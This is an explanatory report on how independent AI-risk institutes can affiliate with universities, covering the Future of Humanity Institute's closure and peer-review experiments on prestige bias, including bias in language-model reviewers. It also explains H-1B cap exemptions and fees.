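# University affiliations for independent AI-risk institutes: joint appointments, degree partnerships and visiting arrangements

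## What a university affiliation without hosting is

Many research institutes are affiliated with a university but not hosted by it. Such an institute has its own legal personality, board and budget, and shares some people, degrees or a library with the university. The affiliation may rest on a signed affiliation agreement, or it may be as informal as a professor working at the institute on Fridays. A hosted institute is legally a unit of the university, which employs its staff, holds its money and can close it.

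The difference between affiliation and hosting is important to AI-risk institutes, which mainly study catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The best-known early centre for this work, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was hosted by the University of Oxford. Oxford closed it in April 2024, which raised the question of whether an institute can use a university's name and work with its academics without being under its control.

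An affiliation usually takes one of three forms, and an institute may use all three. In a joint appointment, one person holds posts at both the institute and the university, under an agreement that divides the duties and the pay. In a degree partnership, the institute teaches or supervises students, while the university admits them and awards the degree. In a visiting arrangement, people stay temporarily at the other institution, or the two institutions exchange access on an ongoing basis, and everyone keeps the same employer.

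### Five questions that separate the cases

Five questions help identify which arrangement an institute has: who employs the staff, who holds the money, who approves appointments, who owns the results, and who can close the institute. Websites are a less reliable guide, because a hosted centre may call itself independent and an independent institute may put a university's crest on its front page. The table gives typical answers to the five questions, but contracts vary, most of all in the middle column.

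| | Hosted centre | Affiliated independent institute | Unaffiliated institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | The university | The institute; the university also employs its share of any joint appointee | The institute |
| Who holds the money? | The university, often in a department's account | The institute | The institute |
| Who approves appointments? | The university's panels | The institute for its own posts, the university for any university title | The institute |
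| Who owns the results? | The university or the author, under university rules | The institute or the author; for shared staff, whatever the contract says | The institute or the author |
| Who can close it? | The university | The institute's board; the university can only end the link | The institute's board |

FHI shows how the first column works in practice. University employees have to follow all of their employer's rules. Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments, and that new hires had to fit Oxford's pay structure. After the institute moved into a building shared with several non-profits, its researchers could not use the nap room because they were university employees.

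Whoever holds an institute's money has power over it, because the institute can't spend a grant until they release it. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's earliest researchers, describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account inside the Faculty of Philosophy, even though both the funder and the university had already approved it.

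Sandberg recalls that faculty members from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels, so candidates needed work those members could follow. Senior people from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. The institute wanted computer scientists and biologists as well as philosophers, so this shaped its research.

Ownership of results probably matters least for an institute that publishes essays, because academics commonly keep the copyright in their papers and books. It matters more for one that builds software to test AI models, because two employers may have a claim on code that a jointly appointed researcher writes. Founders may overlook the related question of who controls the institute's website. FHI lost the ability to update its own in 2022.

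A university that falls out with an affiliated institute can withdraw its titles, students and name. That can do serious damage, but it doesn't close the institute, which keeps its staff and bank account. A sole funder, however, can force any of the three kinds of institute to close by withdrawing its money.

### Legitimacy, and what it means to borrow it

An institute that can hire, pay and publish on its own may still want a university affiliation, partly for practical things such as visas and libraries and partly for credibility. Organisation theorists call this credibility legitimacy, a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper by the standards of its society. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) describes legitimacy as central to the field because it helps to explain how organisations gain support and secure the resources they need to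 survive.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) sets out the standard division of legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive types. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A government office that has to write rules for advanced AI models will value an institute whose staff can test those models, regardless of the institute's affiliation. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's belief that an organization is doing the right thing, whether or not the audience benefits. An AI-risk institute might earn it by refusing money from the companies it studies, or by publishing a finding that embarrasses a donor.

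An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what it is and take it for granted. *Moral multiplexity*, by Reinecke and Bommel, describes this legitimacy as resting on mostly unconscious assumptions that people use to sort an organisation into a category they already have. "A research centre at Oxford" is such a category. A journalist writing about one asks what it has found, but would first ask a new non-profit that studies whether machines might end humanity what kind of organisation it is.

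FHI badly needed this last kind at the start. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. In 2005 the institute had none of these. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, the institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a reason for basing such an institute at Oxford: "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule".

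An affiliation can give an institute borrowed legitimacy, which is credibility based on trust in the university rather than on the institute's own record. Suchman's three types of legitimacy transfer to different degrees. Cognitive legitimacy transfers almost automatically with the university's name. Pragmatic legitimacy hardly transfers at all, since a ministry soon finds out whether a report is useful to it. Moral legitimacy is the most problematic, because a reader who sees the university's name may assume that its rules on research ethics and conflicts of interest apply to the work. They generally do at a hosted centre, but at an affiliated institute they may bind only the joint appointees, or nobody.

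### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin and lasted nineteen years. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made it famous and brought in donors, and just before the pandemic it had around forty staff. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history.

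In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. It said the Faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg adds that a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring.

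According to Ough, the freeze was occasionally lifted through negotiation, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. He also describes a project lost to the restrictions. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. He had been offered a philanthropic grant, part of which would have paid outside software engineers. The university's bureaucracy made the grant too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

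Oxford has explained FHI's closure only in general terms. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the statement it had issued at the closure, which gave no reason for the decision. In it, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided after doing so to close the institute, and that it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field", which researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational bandwidth to manage the institute, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this.

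A rival explanation for the closure is a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, which became public in January 2023 together with his apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the affair had played no part in the closure. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the scandal, so the email cannot have started the institute's decline, though it may have left the institute with fewer supporters when it closed.

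Nearly all of this evidence comes from FHI's side, and the chair of the Faculty declined to be interviewed. It helps that the same people concede many of FHI's faults. Sandberg writes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, thought it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute, a second institute in the same faculty, less zany and "more academically legible". It outlived FHI, so evidently an institute could survive under philosophers if it looked more like philosophy.

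FHI's bad manners explain only part of its trouble with the Faculty. If a charity with its own board is just as careless with paperwork, the most its university partner can do is end the affiliation. The Faculty could stop FHI from fundraising and hiring, and FHI could not refuse because it was not a separate legal entity. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the request was poorly received. Senior staff discussed moving to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They believed the existing structure was stifling them, but were reluctant to leave, partly because they valued the association with Oxford.

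### Wallsten's proposal for a freestanding institute

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) sets out the clearest recent plan for an institute that is affiliated with a university but not controlled by it. Scott Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Nuclear strategy got its working concepts, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, from about fifteen years of research at and around the RAND Corporation, an independent non-profit. Wallsten argues that AI governance has no such vocabulary and no institution whose job is to build one. He says explicitly that the comparison does not depend on AI posing an extinction-level risk, so his institution would study the governance of advanced AI more broadly than an AI-risk institute does, but both have to work out how to keep a university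 link without university control.

He finds a weakness in each existing kind of institution. New government bodies are vulnerable to political change, and industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus. University centres have prestige but depend on the university's changing priorities, and FHI is his main example. He thinks it closed because its outside funding and public profile exceeded its host department's, an imbalance that did not fit a governance structure built for faculty and degree programmes. FHI's own view is similar, although he acknowledges in an appendix that some accounts also point to controversies around the director. He considers Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology vulnerable in the same way, though he calls it productive, so he objects to what a university could do to a centre without claiming that every university does it.

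He proposes an institution with its own board, "able to maintain university affiliations without being subject to university politics". It would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and a budget of about $12 million a year, and would be closer in spirit to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton than to a large laboratory. Donors would have no board seats, vetoes or clawbacks, trustees would serve staggered terms, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

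The affiliation Wallsten describes is mostly a visiting arrangement. Twenty to thirty people a year would come to the institution for three to six months, on stipends of $50,000 to $75,000, and a tenured professor could spend a semester there without giving up tenure. His model is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which since 1984 has combined a small resident faculty with a large network of researchers who keep their main posts elsewhere. He would buy library access, which many institutes seek from a university, out of a $300,000 pool that also pays for computing and data. He does not say which universities the institution would affiliate with, or on what terms.

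The plan leaves the answers to nearly all of the five questions to the institution itself, but the institution must also raise all its own money. Santa Fe shows how hard that can be. Its founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but four decades later it runs on $9 to $11 million a year and had deficits in both 2022 and 2023. Wallsten would like $250 million for his own institution, and suggests that the companies developing frontier AI could provide it through an irrevocable trust. The trust would stop them from withdrawing the money later, but they could still influence the institution at its creation, which is when founders shape an institution most, according to research he cites. Many readers would also find it hard to trust a critic of the AI companies whose whole income came from those companies. A university's name might reduce that distrust, but the money would still come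 from the companies.

Wallsten puts little faith in borrowed reputation. He warns against recruiting established names for legitimacy, and would rather hire whoever does the best work and let the early results build the institution's reputation. This view has some merit, but people can keep associating an institute with a well-known name for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. He still writes of "Oxford's GovAI" about five years after GovAI left the university to become an independent non-profit. His advice is also hardest to follow in the first year, when the institution would have three or four resident scholars, perhaps eight to ten visitors and no record, and a university's name would help it most.

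## Whether a university name changes how research is received

An institute that seeks a university affiliation for its credibility expects people to judge the same work more favourably with the university's name on it. Most tests of that expectation come from peer review. Reviewers know who wrote the paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, so journals and conferences can show the authors' names to some reviewers, hide them from others, and compare the verdicts.

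Names affected how research was received in these experiments, sometimes greatly. But a university's name had a smaller and less consistent effect than a famous person's, and none of the experiments tested the kind of affiliation an independent institute would have.

### The WSDM experiment

The best-known test in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the programme committee in half and let only one half see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half.

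They then estimated what raised the odds that a reviewer who could see the names would score a paper positively, using the scores of reviewers who could not see the names to adjust for the paper's quality. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from the world's top 50 computer science universities as for other papers of the same measured quality. The multiplier was 1.63 for papers with a famous author, defined as having at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications in all, and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook.

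It is easy to misread a multiplier of odds as a multiplier of probability. Suppose that a paper from a lesser-known university has a 15% chance of a positive score. The same paper from a top university would have a chance of about 22%:

1. Turn the probability into odds: 0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 0.176.
2. Multiply by the top-university effect: 0.176 × 1.58 = 0.279.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.279 ÷ (1 + 0.279) = 0.218.

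The gain is therefore about seven percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1.09 to 2.29, which gives probabilities of 16% and 29% by the same three steps. These figures are for one reviewer's recommendation. Tomkins and his co-authors ended the experiment before the reviewers discussed the papers, so reading 22% as the chance of acceptance assumes that final decisions follow individual scores.

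The multiplier may be too high, because the measure of quality was rough. The scores of two reviewers who could not see the names had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top universities were better in ways that these reviewers partly missed, then some of the advantage that the model assigns to the name came from the paper's quality. Or the multiplier may be too low, because even the reviewers who could see the names read anonymised PDFs and saw the authors' names only in the conference software. Tomkins and colleagues think this would have weakened the effect.

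Seeing the names also affected which papers committee members bid to review. Those who could see them bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who could not, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

### Other trials of affiliation

The largest experiment on affiliation alone, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), found almost no effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own field, varying only the author's university and country. On a scale with a 16-point range, any plausible difference between a high-status and a lower-status American university was under 0.3 points. Political scientists were less likely to choose the abstract for a conference when it came from the more prestigious university.

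Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that an online survey with nothing at stake may understate what happens in real reviewing. They also told participants to read the abstract, so they could not detect whether readers skip work from unfamiliar institutions. Their result is still evidence against a large general effect. When they asked whether participants would open the full paper or accept it for a conference, the plausible odds multipliers ranged from 0.68 to 1.35, which excludes the WSDM estimate of 1.58. But their six disciplines did not include computer science.

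Evidence from real submissions is mixed. The American Heart Association's annual meeting received 13,000 abstracts between 2000 and 2004, and single-blind review favoured those from prestigious American institutions. From 1987 to 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under either system, while those at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. *The present and future of peer review*, a review article, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context, which seems fair given these results.

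The newest evidence comes from ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, and matters most for institutes that do technical work. ICLR uses double-blind review but lets authors post their papers online beforehand, so reviewers can often find out who wrote them. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the submissions to ICLR 2026, about 18,800 of which had ratings. It classifies a paper as open if a public version appeared before reviewing began, and as blind if none appeared before the decisions. It also sorts the authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige.

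Ratings rose with prestige in both groups, by 0.050 points per tier for blind papers and 0.071 for open ones, when the tier was averaged over a paper's authors. The gap of 0.021 is statistically significant but small. Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, it adds up to 0.19 points, and ICLR reviewers choose between scores two points apart. When Zhao's team used only the first author's institution, the gap fell to 0.007 and was no longer significant.

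Even these figures may be too high, because authors who post early tend to come from better-ranked universities. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound. The gap was largest for papers near the acceptance borderline, so a well-known institution might change a close decision but would not get a poor paper accepted.

### The effect of a famous author

Personal fame has produced much larger effects. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

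The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had named no author. Of these, 65.4% recommended rejection when the manuscript named only Inoua, 48.2% when it named no one, and 22.6% when it named only Smith. In the terms used for the WSDM results, the odds of a reviewer not recommending rejection were about 6.5 times as high under Smith's name as under Inoua's.

Smith's name also made people more willing to review. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed when it named him, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they agreed judged the paper more leniently than those who found out later, which offset part of his disadvantage.

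The contrast between the two men is about as extreme as academia allows, and the experiment used only one manuscript. It also did not test the effect of a university's name, because both men worked at Chapman University in California. Huber and colleagues kept the affiliation constant so that any difference would come from the person.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied a more ordinary kind of standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that writes technical standards for the internet. Its staff announced each new proposal by email, and between 2000 and 2003 they often replaced some authors' names with "et al." when they were busy. The full list still appeared on the proposal's front page.

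An earlier version of *Status, Quality, and Attention* examined what happened when "et al." hid a prominent author, defined as someone who had chaired one of the body's working groups, a role much like editing a journal. Among 3,719 proposals that people had submitted on their own initiative, those that showed a chair's name were 10 percentage points more likely to become official publications, against a base rate of 5.5%. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those 10 points, beyond the effect of hiding an ordinary author's name. About two-thirds of the chairs' advantage therefore came from readers seeing the name in an email. The published version puts the share at up to three-quarters.

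The estimate is based on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair, and readers may not have cared about the chairmanship itself. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for how many documents the hidden authors had already published, that record, not the chairmanship, explained the effect.

Hiding names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals, many of which working groups had in effect commissioned. Those proposals would have received a careful reading anyway. The others competed for attention with about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages each, and a proposal that displayed a chair's name was mentioned on more of the body's email lists. Names seem to have helped mainly by getting a proposal read and discussed. An AI-risk institute might therefore gain more from a university's name on an unsolicited report than on one that a ministry had commissioned.

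Attention can't be the whole explanation, however. Huber's reviewers had all agreed to report on the manuscript, and the name still changed their verdicts.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers increasingly use language models to help write reviews. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that models may have substantially altered up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. If models favour prestigious universities, affiliation with one could help an institute even when the reviewer doesn't care about university names.

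Older language models do favor papers from higher-ranked universities, though usually only mildly. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, attaching each paper in turn to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons ended in a tie. Where the ratings differed, all nine models favored the higher-ranked university more often. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which rated accepted papers higher under the higher-ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

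The preference was stronger in the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible score before it gives one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate an average score. On that measure, Ministral 8B, which had given the same score in 94% of cases, favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers and the weaker one in 26.6%. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation explicitly. One called it "a good sign" that the authors came from Carnegie Mellon University, and another raised a concern about limited resources because the author was at the University of Lagos.

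Howell's team ran a larger test on a single model, GPT-4o-mini, with ten published papers and 402,500 responses. They compared Harvard and Stanford with two little-known public universities in the same states. Acting as a reviewer, the model gave papers from the little-known universities quality scores 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting them 7.2% of the time, compared with an average of 6.7%. The difference in rejections was barely statistically significant. Howell and colleagues expect a bigger effect on weaker papers, because all ten of theirs had already appeared in a leading journal and were unlikely to be rejected.

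In September 2026 Zhao's team reported testing five much newer models, three Claude models from Anthropic and two GPT models from OpenAI. Each model rated 600 ICLR submissions several times, while the team changed the description of the author but not the text. All except GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher ratings when the author was described as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when the author was less established. The increase was between 0.2 and 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, and 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.

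Reputation therefore still influences newer models, but Zhao's descriptions mentioned only the author's career, not a university. The direct evidence that models favour a prestigious affiliation still comes from older models. Conference organisers could also remove the effect by leaving the author's details out of what the model reads.

### From a main employer to an affiliated institute

All of the affiliation experiments treat the university as the author's employer or leave readers to assume that it is. Macharla Vasu and Howell gave each fictional author a single affiliation, and Zhao's team took the current institution from each author's profile. None of the experiments tested an adjunct title or a university listed as a second affiliation below an independent institute, so an institute that expects the WSDM effect from either arrangement is extrapolating.

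How much a second affiliation affects readers probably depends on why university names influence them. A skimming reader who notices familiar names may respond to "Oxford" wherever it appears, so a second affiliation could have nearly as much effect as a first. A reader who takes the name as evidence that the researcher passed a demanding selection process should give less weight to an adjunct title, which universities often award without a full competition. That reader might also think less of an institute that seemed to overstate its link to a university, and misleading affiliation lines have caused separate problems.

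The experiments also mostly compare famous universities with obscure ones, whereas an independent institute wants to know whether it would do better with a university than with none. At WSDM, Tomkins's team also checked whether papers did better when most of their authors worked at an academic institution rather than a company, government body or non-profit. The odds multiplier was 1.07, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.7, so they found no benefit from being academic as such. The advantage went to top universities and, even more, to top companies. In Blank's trial, authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. An institute should therefore not expect much from the name of a university that its readers don't already admire.

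In an experiment published in 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve papers to the journals that had already published them, using invented names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review, often citing serious flaws in method. This suggests that an unfamiliar name may put a new institute at a disadvantage, but Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original names for comparison, and reviewers disagree so often that some of the nine would have been rejected anyway.

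An institute may gain more from a respected person's name than from a university's. In Huber's experiment, the famous name had an effect even without a more prestigious employer, and at WSDM, a famous author had an effect separate from that of a top university. A joint appointment with a leading computer scientist would bring the institute both the scientist's reputation and the university's. Hiring the scientist outright would also bring the scientist's reputation, but many are unwilling to leave their universities.

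Much of an AI-risk institute's technical work will gain little from a university name, because most major AI conferences use double-blind review. The name can influence reviewers there only if they find the paper online or guess who wrote it. It is more likely to matter for reports, grant applications and papers at single-blind journals, where readers see it from the start.

Policymakers and journalists may matter more to such an institute than reviewers do, but these experiments tested only academics, engineers and language models. Simcoe and Waguespack draw on the idea from sociology that people rely more on status when quality is hard to judge. If so, a legislator's aide with no training in machine learning should give a university's name more weight than a specialist reviewer would.

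Some of these readers now use chatbots to find experts, which could help institutes affiliated with famous universities. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gupta and Ranjan in which top-ranked universities made up 72% of models' suggestions but under 9% of real enrolment. However, models may not count an affiliated institute as part of its university.

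### Whether prestige is evidence of quality

In several of these experiments, well-known authors at prestigious universities did less well when reviewers couldn't see their names, so the quality of their research doesn't fully explain their advantage. It may explain part of it, which would make it rational to favour work from a leading university. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* acknowledges that these authors presumably reached their positions by being exceptionally good researchers.

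A reviewer with a few hours can't rerun the experiments or check every line of a proof, and may reasonably treat the author's record as further evidence that the work is sound. An author's name would then change verdicts even if every reviewer were trying to be accurate.

Simcoe and Waguespack tried to separate accurate judgement from favouritism with a test from the economist Gary Becker. If prominent authors are favoured, some of their weaker proposals will be accepted, and their published work should be worse on average than other people's. They measured quality by later citations. Other internet standards cited the chairs' documents more often, which could itself be deference. Citations from patents, whose authors had less reason to flatter anyone, showed no clear difference. Citations from academic articles gave some evidence that the chairs' work was weaker, but it was inconclusive.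 They tentatively concluded that the names had been a useful guide to quality, but warned that the test can mislead if prominent authors also produce more of the outstanding work.

Howell's team take the opposite view of their own results. They argue that a model that marked a paper down for its author's affiliation was biased, because the manuscripts were identical and the university's name could add no information about the work. That is right in one sense, since the experimenters knew that the text never changed. But the model received one manuscript at a time, with no indication that the others were identical. An evaluator who made sensible use of a real link between universities and quality would have shown the same pattern. An experiment with identical papers can therefore prove that names influence verdicts, but not that the influence is unreasonable.

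A university name probably matters less the more of the work readers can check. If a paper includes its full argument and data, a careful reader has little need to know where the author works. But readers have to trust the researchers when a report relies on private interviews or on tests of an AI model that outsiders can't repeat, so the researchers' track record is relevant.

This defence of prestige is weaker when an independent institute is only affiliated with the university. A leading university's name is informative about its researchers largely because the university selected them against strong competition and can discipline them for misconduct. An independent institute chooses its own staff. If the university followed its normal procedures, it has vetted the joint appointees, but it may never have assessed the colleagues who wrote the rest of a report. A reader who trusts the whole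 report because of the university's name is wrongly assuming that the university selected most of its authors.

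## What an affiliation gives in practice: visas, grants, ethics review and libraries

Immigration officers, grant agencies and publishers apply written rules, which differ in the university ties they require. Some require a signed agreement between the institute and a university, some require only that one researcher holds a university post, and many require no ties at all. An AI-risk institute can get most of what it needs without an affiliation. The main exceptions are public grants in some countries and cheap access to journals.

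### The H-1B visa and the affiliation test

The H-1B is the usual American work visa for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree. The employer petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for it. The law allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American institution, and USCIS holds a lottery when demand exceeds this cap. An institute can therefore choose a researcher and still fail to get the visa. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for fiscal year 2027, according to BioSpace's *As H-1B visa changes keep coming, biopharmas adjust hiring approach* (2026).

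Universities are exempt from the cap, and so are nonprofits that are "related to or affiliated with" one. The regulation, which the international education association NAFSA reproduces in *8 CFR 214.2(h)*, accepts a nonprofit that meets any one of these conditions:

- It shares ownership or control with the university, under the same board or federation.
- The university operates it.
- It is attached to the university as a member, branch, cooperative or subsidiary.
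- It has a formal written affiliation agreement with the university that sets up an active working relationship for research or education, and one of its fundamental activities is to contribute directly to the university's research or education mission.

Only the last of these suits an institute that wants to remain independent. The agreement must be in writing, so having a professor work at the institute on Fridays isn't enough for an exemption. The agreement can be simple, though. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, lists memorandums of understanding, contracts and intern placement agreements as possible evidence. An agreement that only licensed the university's name would probably fail, because it would create no working relationship.

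The word "fundamental" is less demanding than it sounds. The immigration law firm Fragomen, in *An Expansion of H-1B Quota Exemptions for Nonprofits*, reads it to mean important or essential, and says that the university relationship need not be one of the nonprofit's purposes. The regulation also allows a nonprofit to have several fundamental activities. An institute that supervises a university's doctoral students, or runs a research project with one of its laboratories, would have a good case, but one that just gives a guest lecture every spring would not. The university must also be accredited and American, so an agreement with Oxford would not help.

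### Exemption without an affiliation

Many AI-risk institutes don't need to pass the affiliation test, because nonprofit research organisations are themselves exempt from the H-1B cap. The Department of Homeland Security's *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024), which took effect on 17 January 2025, made it easier to qualify for this exemption. Research now has to be only a fundamental activity of the nonprofit, which previously had to be "primarily engaged" in it. This helps institutes that also run training programmes, advise governments or campaign for legislation.

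An affiliation agreement is therefore most valuable to a nonprofit that does little research, such as one that mainly trains newcomers to the field. A research institute can use it as a second argument if a USCIS officer doubts that its research alone qualifies it. Both arguments require the institute to be a recognised nonprofit. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King notes in *Major Updates to H-1B Program and Other Nonimmigrant Visa Classifications* (2025) that a nonprofit must be recognised by the tax authorities to avoid one of the ordinary H-1B fees. The cap exemption uses the same definition of a nonprofit, so a new institute should settle its tax status before it makes job offers.

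The regulation also exempts some employees of institutes that qualify under neither test, including companies. These employees must spend at least half their working time on duties that directly further the research or teaching of a university or other qualifying body. Remote work counts because the exemption depends on their duties rather than where they work.

A researcher with a cap-exempt H-1B job at a university can take a second job at an institute that is subject to the cap without entering the lottery. Each employer files its own petition, but the institute's can't outlast the university's. According to NAFSA, if the university job ends early, the researcher generally becomes subject to the cap, and USCIS may revoke permission for the institute job. The institute could therefore lose a full member of staff if the university declines to renew a part-time post.

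### The $100,000 payment

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions. At first, lawyers did not know whether it applied to employers exempt from the cap. Morgan Lewis' *Summary of White House Announcements Impacting the H-1B Program* (2025) described "continuing uncertainty" on this point and reported that several such employers had filed petitions to find out.

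Cap-exempt employers owe the $100,000 H-1B payment whenever it is in force. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) applied it to the lottery and to "any other H-1B petitions". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS Announce $100,000 H-1B Fee* summarises the criteria USCIS then published in October 2025, which depend on the worker's situation and not on the type of employer. The payment applies mainly to people outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa. A graduate already in the country on a student visa can usually change status without triggering it.

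Employers can ask for an exception to the payment, but few are likely to get one. Under USCIS's *H-1B Specialty Occupations* (2025), the employer must show that the worker's presence is in the national interest, that no American is available for the job, that the worker poses no threat, and that requiring the payment would significantly undermine the country's interests. An AI-risk institute could argue on national security grounds, but it would struggle to prove that no American could do the work.

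Nobody currently has to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Trump extended the requirement in September to 21 September 2027. On 30 September a second judge, in California, barred the agencies from enforcing it until they go through the formal process for making regulations. The government appealed on 9 October and asked for that order to be suspended, and officials expect the dispute may reach the Supreme Court, according to the Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026).

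USCIS has announced that it intends to collect the H-1B fee if the courts lift the block, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). It is unclear whether the fee would then apply to petitions filed during the block, so an institute filing now should ask a lawyer before spending the money on something else.

A separate proposal would make the cap exemption much more valuable. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap, on top of all other payments. Exempt employers would not owe the fee. The department had not issued a final rule by October.

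### An example with three researchers

Suppose a nonprofit institute in California wants to hire three researchers who live abroad. None has an American degree or has held an H-1B visa.

If the institute is subject to the cap, it registers all three researchers in the spring. A rough estimate of each one's chance is 31%, which is the 65,000 places open to people with foreign degrees divided by the 211,600 registrations. At that rate, the chance that all three succeed is 0.31³, or about 3%, and the chance that none does is 0.69³, or about 33%. The real odds are better, because USCIS selects more registrations than there are places to allow for employers who drop out. The lottery also now favours better-paid jobs. But even if each researcher had a 50% chance, the institute would get all three only one time in eight. Those selected could start in October at the earliest.

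An exempt institute can file for all three at any time of year, without entering the lottery. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, puts the ordinary government fees at about $3,380 per petition for most employers. The table excludes lawyers' fees.

| Cost of three petitions | Subject to the cap | Exempt from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government fees | About $10,140 | $10,140 at most, since many nonprofits pay less |
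| Extra if the courts restore the proclaimed payment | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Extra if the proposed fee becomes law | $309,795 | Nothing |
| Extra if both happen | $609,795 | $300,000 |

The exemption is already worth having for the certainty it gives, and it could become worth over $300,000 for three hires. But an institute that qualifies as a research organisation would get the exemption without a university, so an institute should ask an immigration lawyer whether it qualifies before offering a university anything in return for an affiliation agreement.

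Employers may also have to pay H-1B workers more. A rule that would raise these workers' minimum pay reached its final review in November 2026. The version proposed in March would lift the entry-level minimum from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local wages for the occupation, according to the Hindustan Times article *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026).

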